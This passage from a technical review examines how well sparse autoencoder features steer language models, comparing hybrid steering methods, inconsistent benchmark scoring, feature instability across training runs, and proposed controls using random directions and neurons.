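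### Steering fewer tokens

If steering where it isn't needed causes part of the damage, leaving some tokens unsteered should reduce it. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Token, Right Time* with a vector made from ten dictionary features, which they chose by comparing examples of the target with neutral text. They expected such a vector to be less entangled with other properties than a mean-difference vector, but their experiments can't confirm that because they used the same vector throughout and varied only which tokens to steer.

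They used the largest steering strength that preserved fluency on a separate set of texts. Even so, steering every token of the smaller Gemma 2 away from toxicity raised the perplexity of its answers to ordinary instructions from 23.0 to 41.2. Two judge models preferred the steered answers to unsteered ones only 43 and 45 percent of the time. A controller that steered about half of the tokens, mainly where the text had drifted from the target, kept perplexity at 23.9, and the judges preferred its answers 56 percent of the time. Steering a random half of the tokens gave a perplexity of 30.2 and preferences of 50 and 52 percent, so it mattered which tokens were steered as well as how many.

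For fear and sadness, the controller achieved about 90 percent of the full effect while applying the vector to half the tokens. Fear still made answers less useful, with the judges preferring them in only 45 and 46 percent of cases. But changing when the vector was applied considerably reduced the damage without altering the vector.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

AxBench could serve as a shared benchmark. Gerlach (2026), in *Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders*, used it to test a hybrid method on the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The method ranks features by how active they are on contrasting examples, and GPT-5.2 then keeps those whose promoted tokens fit the concept. Gerlach reports better steering than comparable methods that need no training, but this is again a developer's own test. Xie, Ye and colleagues, and Miao and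 colleagues all used other benchmarks, and none of them included SAE-TS, FGAA, SDCV or SAE-SSV.

When another team did run a named hybrid, it was usually as a baseline for the team's own method, as with SAE-TS in the FGAA study and SDCV in Morise's. The developers' own tests differ in almost every respect:

| Method | Model | Test | Scoring | Strongest baseline | Settings chosen on the test? | Check for damage |
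|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-TS | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, base | 9 topics | gpt-4o-mini, behaviour × coherence | Mean difference | Yes, strength | Coherence; MMLU in a later re-run |
| FGAA | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, base | 9 topics | Behaviour × coherence | SAE-TS | Yes, including number of features | Perplexity, MMLU, MMLU-Pro |
| SAE-RSV | Llama 3 8B, instruct | 5 behaviours, 50 questions each | GPT-4o-mini, success rate | LoRA | Yes, three strengths and number of features | Variety of word sequences |
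| DESSIRT | Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 7 question types, 200 topics | Qwen3.6-27B, success rate | Prompting | Yes | Fluency and form ratings |
| YaPO | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Customs of 15 countries or regions | Accuracy, ratings out of 10 | BiPO | Not for YaPO on the 9B model | MMLU |
| G-SAE | Llama 3 8B, base | 4 tasks | Average of concept and language scores | Mean difference | Toxicity strength came from tests with G-SAE | Grammar and spelling |

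The formulas give different numbers even for identical texts. If a method scores 0.6 out of 1 for the concept and 0.8 out of 1 for text quality, the SAE-TS evaluation multiplies the two scores to get 0.48, while the G-SAE evaluation averages them to get 0.70. A success rate could be almost any value, depending on what the judge counts as a success.

Ye and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge affects scores by rescoring the same outputs with Gemma-3-27B instead of Qwen2.5-14B, using the same criterion. For one set of vectors on Llama, the success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.86. The ranking of the main sources of activations stayed broadly the same, so a change of judge can leave comparisons within a study intact even when it makes comparisons between studies unreliable.

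Each method's lead over the mean-difference vector isn't comparable across studies either, because that baseline's score also varies. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, it more than doubled with a better source of activations. A hybrid can look impressive because its developers built a weak baseline. A fair ranking would need the same examples, model and judge for every method, with steering strengths chosen on prompts not used in the test.

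It would also need a test of general ability. Phi-3 Mini still wrote coherent text when its arithmetic collapsed, so ratings of fluency, spelling or word variety would probably not have shown the damage.

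## What do the results imply about dictionaries trained without labels?

Dictionaries trained without labels contain many directions that are useful for steering, but a concept seldom has a single feature that both detects it and produces it in the model's output. The hybrid results make it unlikely that bad descriptions alone caused the low AxBench scores. It is still unclear how much the learned features matter, because the hybrid studies didn't, for comparison, build vectors from random directions or the model's own neurons, using the same labels and the same small number of directions.

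There are four main explanations for why single features steer poorly:

- The dictionary has a suitable feature, but its description is wrong or the researcher picked a different one.
- The dictionary has no feature for the concept, or it divides the concept among many features.
- The direction that detects a concept differs from the direction that makes the model express it.
- The learned features have no special status. A dictionary helps only by limiting a vector to a few directions, and any other basis (a set of directions for building vectors) would do as well.

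More than one of these can be true, but they predict different results for hybrid methods.

### Suitable features that nobody chose

If poor selection were the whole problem, better selection alone would make single features work as well as supervised vectors. For some concepts on the larger Gemma 2, choosing features by their output or naming them with human tags brought them close to ReFT-r1 or LoRA. But the output filter also dropped some concepts, and the experiment doesn't show whether the dictionary had better features for those.

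SAE-TS provides stronger evidence that steering performance depends on more than which features are selected. It targeted the same features as the decoder-direction baseline and changed only the steering vector, yet it steered far better.

An older experiment also suggests that feature selection is not the only problem. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) evaluated unsupervised dictionaries against supervised ones built from known task variables. GPT-2 Small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Three variables describe each sentence: the repeated name, the other name, and the order of the two names. The supervised dictionaries had features for the values of these variables.

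Makelov and colleagues tested how well dictionaries could control a model, using pairs of sentences that differed in one variable. An algorithm searched for a few features to remove from the first sentence's activation and a few to add from the second's, so that the model would behave as if it had read the second sentence. The search ran separately for each sentence and did not depend on what the features meant, so wrong descriptions could not affect the result. The unsupervised dictionaries still controlled the model less well than the supervised ones. This was true even of autoencoders trained on the task's own sentences, although they needed fewer changes than autoencoders trained on general web text.

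This was a narrow task on a small model, and the search matched activations instead of directly optimising the model's answer. A better search might have narrowed the gap.

### Missing and divided concepts

Makelov and colleagues also observed two ways an autoencoder can fail to give a concept its own feature. In feature occlusion, it learns only the stronger of two variables, even if that variable is only slightly stronger. In over-splitting, it breaks a binary variable into many features that are hard to interpret. Both failures also occurred in simple artificial data.

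Dictionaries trained without labels seem especially likely to miss rare concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained 71 percent of the variance. But three of them, including JumpReLU, the type used in Gemma Scope, recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and almost all of those were among the most common. The fourth recovered 43 percent. The test may be harsher than real conditions, since it has 32 directions per dimension, while a dictionary of 16,384 features for the smaller Gemma 2 has about seven.

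Chance also affects which concepts get a feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random initialization. They matched the features in each pair of dictionaries one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

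Only 30 percent of about 131,000 features were shared between dictionaries for a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 percent of about 32,000 for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 percent of features still appeared in only one. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

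A dictionary downloaded from a public collection for steering may therefore lack a feature that another training run would have found. Comparing several Gemma Scope dictionaries may not reveal the missing feature, because Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the collection started from the same random seed.

But the missing features may not matter much. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other dictionaries, though their test was less strict because it compared only decoder directions. They called features unstable if they reappeared in at most 5 percent of runs and stable if they did so in at least 95 percent. Unstable features mostly responded to capital letters, punctuation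 or fragments of words. Deleting them harmed the model's predictions much less than deleting a quarter as many stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features from different runs occupy much the same part of activation space. They infer that different runs often learn different bases for the same region. Suppose a concept points along $(1, 0)$. One dictionary may have a feature in that direction, while another has two features along $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$. Each of these two has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the concept, but their sum points exactly along it. The result of steering with one feature then depends on the dictionary, while a weighted combination of features can give the same vector from both. However, some overlap between runs is unsurprising, because by one measure unstable features fill around 60 percent of the available dimensions.

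If dictionaries divide concepts this way, combining features should improve steering, especially for broad behaviours. Several results are consistent with this. FGAA's combinations beat SAE-TS's single features on average, and adding neighbouring features raised success rates slightly. In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, single features did better than mean-difference vectors on everyday things such as coffee but worse on tone and style.

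Some failures occur because a behaviour is divided among several features, but not every broad behaviour needs more than one. For anger on the larger Gemma 2 model, FGAA's search selected a single feature. Fang and colleagues also found single features that controlled broad reasoning strategies better than contrastive vectors did.

### Detecting a concept and causing it

If the direction that detects a concept differs from the one that makes the model produce it, it should help to keep the feature as a target but steer with a direction other than its decoder direction. SAE-TS did this successfully, although its bias term may account for some of the gain. This change can be necessary because a feature's decoder direction can produce the wrong output, as when steering with a month feature made the model write years.

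If this explanation is right, features should also steer better in later layers, because Arad and colleagues found that features that drive the output tend to occur there. The evidence is mixed. When they re-ran AxBench, unfiltered features scored higher at layer 31 than at layer 20, but in the original AxBench results, these features scored slightly lower at the later layer of both models.

In July 2026, Hoang and colleagues tested whether a feature has one consistent effect at all. They used three dictionaries of about 65,000 features for layer 12 of the smaller Gemma 2, each from a different type of autoencoder. For each feature they did the following:

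1. Encode an activation in which the feature is active, and decode it once with the feature and once without.
2. Run both reconstructions through the rest of the model and subtract the resulting token scores. Using a reconstruction in both cases keeps the dictionary's reconstruction error out of the comparison.
3. Repeat this in up to 64 contexts, scale each change in token scores to length one, and compare the changes.

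If $u_i$ is the scaled change in context $i$ and there are $n$ contexts, the average agreement is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k} u_i\cdot u_k .$$

A value near 1 means that removing the feature always changes the token scores in the same direction. When agreement was low, Hoang and colleagues checked for other patterns, such as opposite effects along one line or effects confined to a few dimensions.

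Hoang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature. Value-like features are tied to stable information, such as the country a city is in. Pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word or applying a rule about made-up creatures. They searched for value-like features by looking for ones that could change a city's country without changing its other attributes, and for pointer-like features by looking for ones active on at least 90 percent of a task's examples.

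| Features | Analysed | One consistent direction | A few dimensions | Scattered or unresolved | No pattern supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 441 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 759 |
| Pointer-like, all three | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 |

Only 28 of almost 10,900 cases had one consistent direction. The pointer-like features still affected the model's performance. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine of them together in one word-classification task, accuracy on questions the model had previously answered correctly fell to 18.4 percent. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6 percent on average.

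The scattered effects make sense for copying, because a feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to promote different tokens. A fixed vector, whatever its source, is poorly suited to controlling an operation whose output depends on the prompt in this way.

The result is less informative about steering towards a topic or tone. A wedding feature could promote "bride" in one sentence and "venue" in another. These would count as different directions under the measure, but a judge would accept both as being about weddings. The value-like group is also very broad. To control a single attribute, the search selected 12,900 features, a fifth of the ReLU dictionary, and many of them may contribute little individually. Finally, Hoang and colleagues removed features at their natural strength, while steering usually amplifies them far beyond it.

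They also didn't test supervised steering vectors in the same way, and these may be no more consistent. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on its strength. He also trained two vectors that each worked for their own task but produced an unrelated one when added together. These examples show that a direction need not have a fixed meaning, even when labels helped to find it, and that adding two useful directions can fail. Hewitt built the vectors to behave this way, so they don't show that the problem is common.

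### The dictionary as a constraint

A fixed set of feature weights decodes to an ordinary dense vector, so a dictionary can only help in finding a good vector. If the features' meanings don't help with this search, a dense vector trained equally well should perform as well as a sparse one. YaPO's mixed results against its dense counterpart, BiPO, don't show whether the meanings help, because the dense vector may have trained too slowly.

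Some experiments outside steering suggest that learned features may matter less than their descriptions imply. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 while keeping part of each autoencoder random or close to it. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move only while their cosine similarity with those values was at least 0.8. A third version had a random encoder.

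These baselines scored 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 when a single feature had to identify a concept, compared with 0.72. Their automatic descriptions were almost as accurate, at 0.87 compared with 0.90.

A cosine similarity of 0.8 to a random direction still leaves considerable room for learning. If a direction of length one consists of a random part of length 0.8 and a learned part at right angles to it, the learned part has length 0.6. The direction can therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a real concept, while a purely random direction in the smaller Gemma 2 typically has about 0.02. The editing test may also be so easy that good and bad bases both do well on it. Hoang and colleagues used a version of it to find their value-like features, and it selected thousands at once. With so many directions available,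 even a random basis can express a wide range of edits, so steering with a single feature is a much harder test.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data. For one type of dictionary on the smaller Gemma 2, training on 5 million tokens reproduced 2 percent of the features in a reference dictionary trained on 500 million, and training on 50 million reproduced 29 percent. Yet the smallest training set gave similar results in reconstruction, in identifying concepts from one feature, and in removing one class of information without disturbing others. Evidently, two dictionaries can have very different features and be about equally useful. This doesn't imply that a random basis would be as useful, because each dictionary may have learned a good description of the same activations.

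### The missing control

A direct test would build each hybrid vector again from other directions. Every version would have the form

$$v_B = \sum_{f \in S} w_f\, b_f, \qquad |S| = k,$$

where $b_f$ are directions from the basis $B$, $w_f$ are their weights, and $k$ is the number of directions allowed. The labelled examples, $k$, the rule for choosing directions and the method of fitting weights should be the same for every basis. So should the effort spent on tuning the strength, with prompts that don't appear in the test.

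Dictionary features could usefully be compared with at least three alternatives: random directions, principal components and neurons. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. Some studies have used a principal component as a baseline steering vector, but that doesn't test whether a sparse combination of components could replace a sparse combination of features. Random directions and principal components have no trained encoder, so the comparison could use gradient pursuit to find the weights for every basis, or train an encoder for random decoder directions as Korznikov and colleagues did.

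The random control is harder to beat when $k$ is larger. In a space of about 2,300 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with a given target, so it reproduces less than 1 percent of the target's squared length. A random basis would therefore almost certainly fail for a method that uses one feature. But if an algorithm adds directions one at a time, always choosing the best match for what remains, 100 of them can reproduce roughly half of the squared length, and 1,500 nearly all of it. Liu, Wang and Zou steered with between 100 and 1,500 features, so their method particularly needs this control.

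A random basis that reproduces the mean-difference vector also reproduces its confounds. If a hybrid vector still beat the random version, the dictionary would have helped separate the behaviour from those confounds. If the random version improved on the mean-difference vector as much as the hybrid did, the gain would have to come from restricting or tuning the vector.

The hybrid studies contain only partial versions of this test. Wang and Koehn's language features did better than an equal number of raw coordinates, but three coordinates can express very few directions. Liu, Wang and Zou's neighbouring features did slightly better than random features from the same pool, but the pool was built using both the dictionary and the labels. Both results suggest that the choice of directions matters, but they don't show that an autoencoder is needed to find them.

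Neurons are probably the hardest baseline to beat. Each neuron in a feedforward layer adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so the model already has many candidate steering vectors. Researchers long considered neurons too hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Recent work has weakened that objection. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that short descriptions can capture what neurons do.

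In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, done for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password cracker John the Ripper, but the automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention the name. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a control could draw its candidates from more than one layer.

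*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) comes closest to the missing test. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activate them most, and the tokens they promote. The output vectors of these neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. This makes it harder to credit good steering to a learned dictionary, but a full control would use the same labelled examples as the hybrid method to choose neurons, and would steer with the same number of directions.

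### Acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Dictionaries may also be more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*. Steering and text classification start with a concept someone has already named, whereas sparse autoencoders have done well in tasks where the goal is to find the concept. For example, researchers used one to find out what makes people click on headlines. Researchers also used a related method to find that a model's "rabbit" feature was active before the model wrote the line of a poem that ended with that word.

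An unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in steering, where its errors directly affect the generated text. A researcher who uses a feature to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests attract readers can then label headlines for that topic and test the hypothesis without the feature. Peng and colleagues add that prompting is hard to beat because developers train models to follow instructions. This explains the advantage of prompts, but not why ReFT-r1 and mean-difference vectors also beat dictionary features in AxBench.

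The obvious reply is that steering results are improving, which Peng and colleagues accept for known concepts, citing Arad and colleagues. Fang and colleagues provide a stronger counterexample because they named their reasoning strategies in advance and had to find a feature for each, whereas a filter can drop the concepts that lack a good feature.

Hybrid methods also blur the distinction. The labels specify a known behaviour, while the dictionary can reveal something unknown about the vector or the model. For example, Hiramatsu and colleagues found separate themes within a medical contrast, and Xie produced capital letters using a feature whose description had nothing to do with them.
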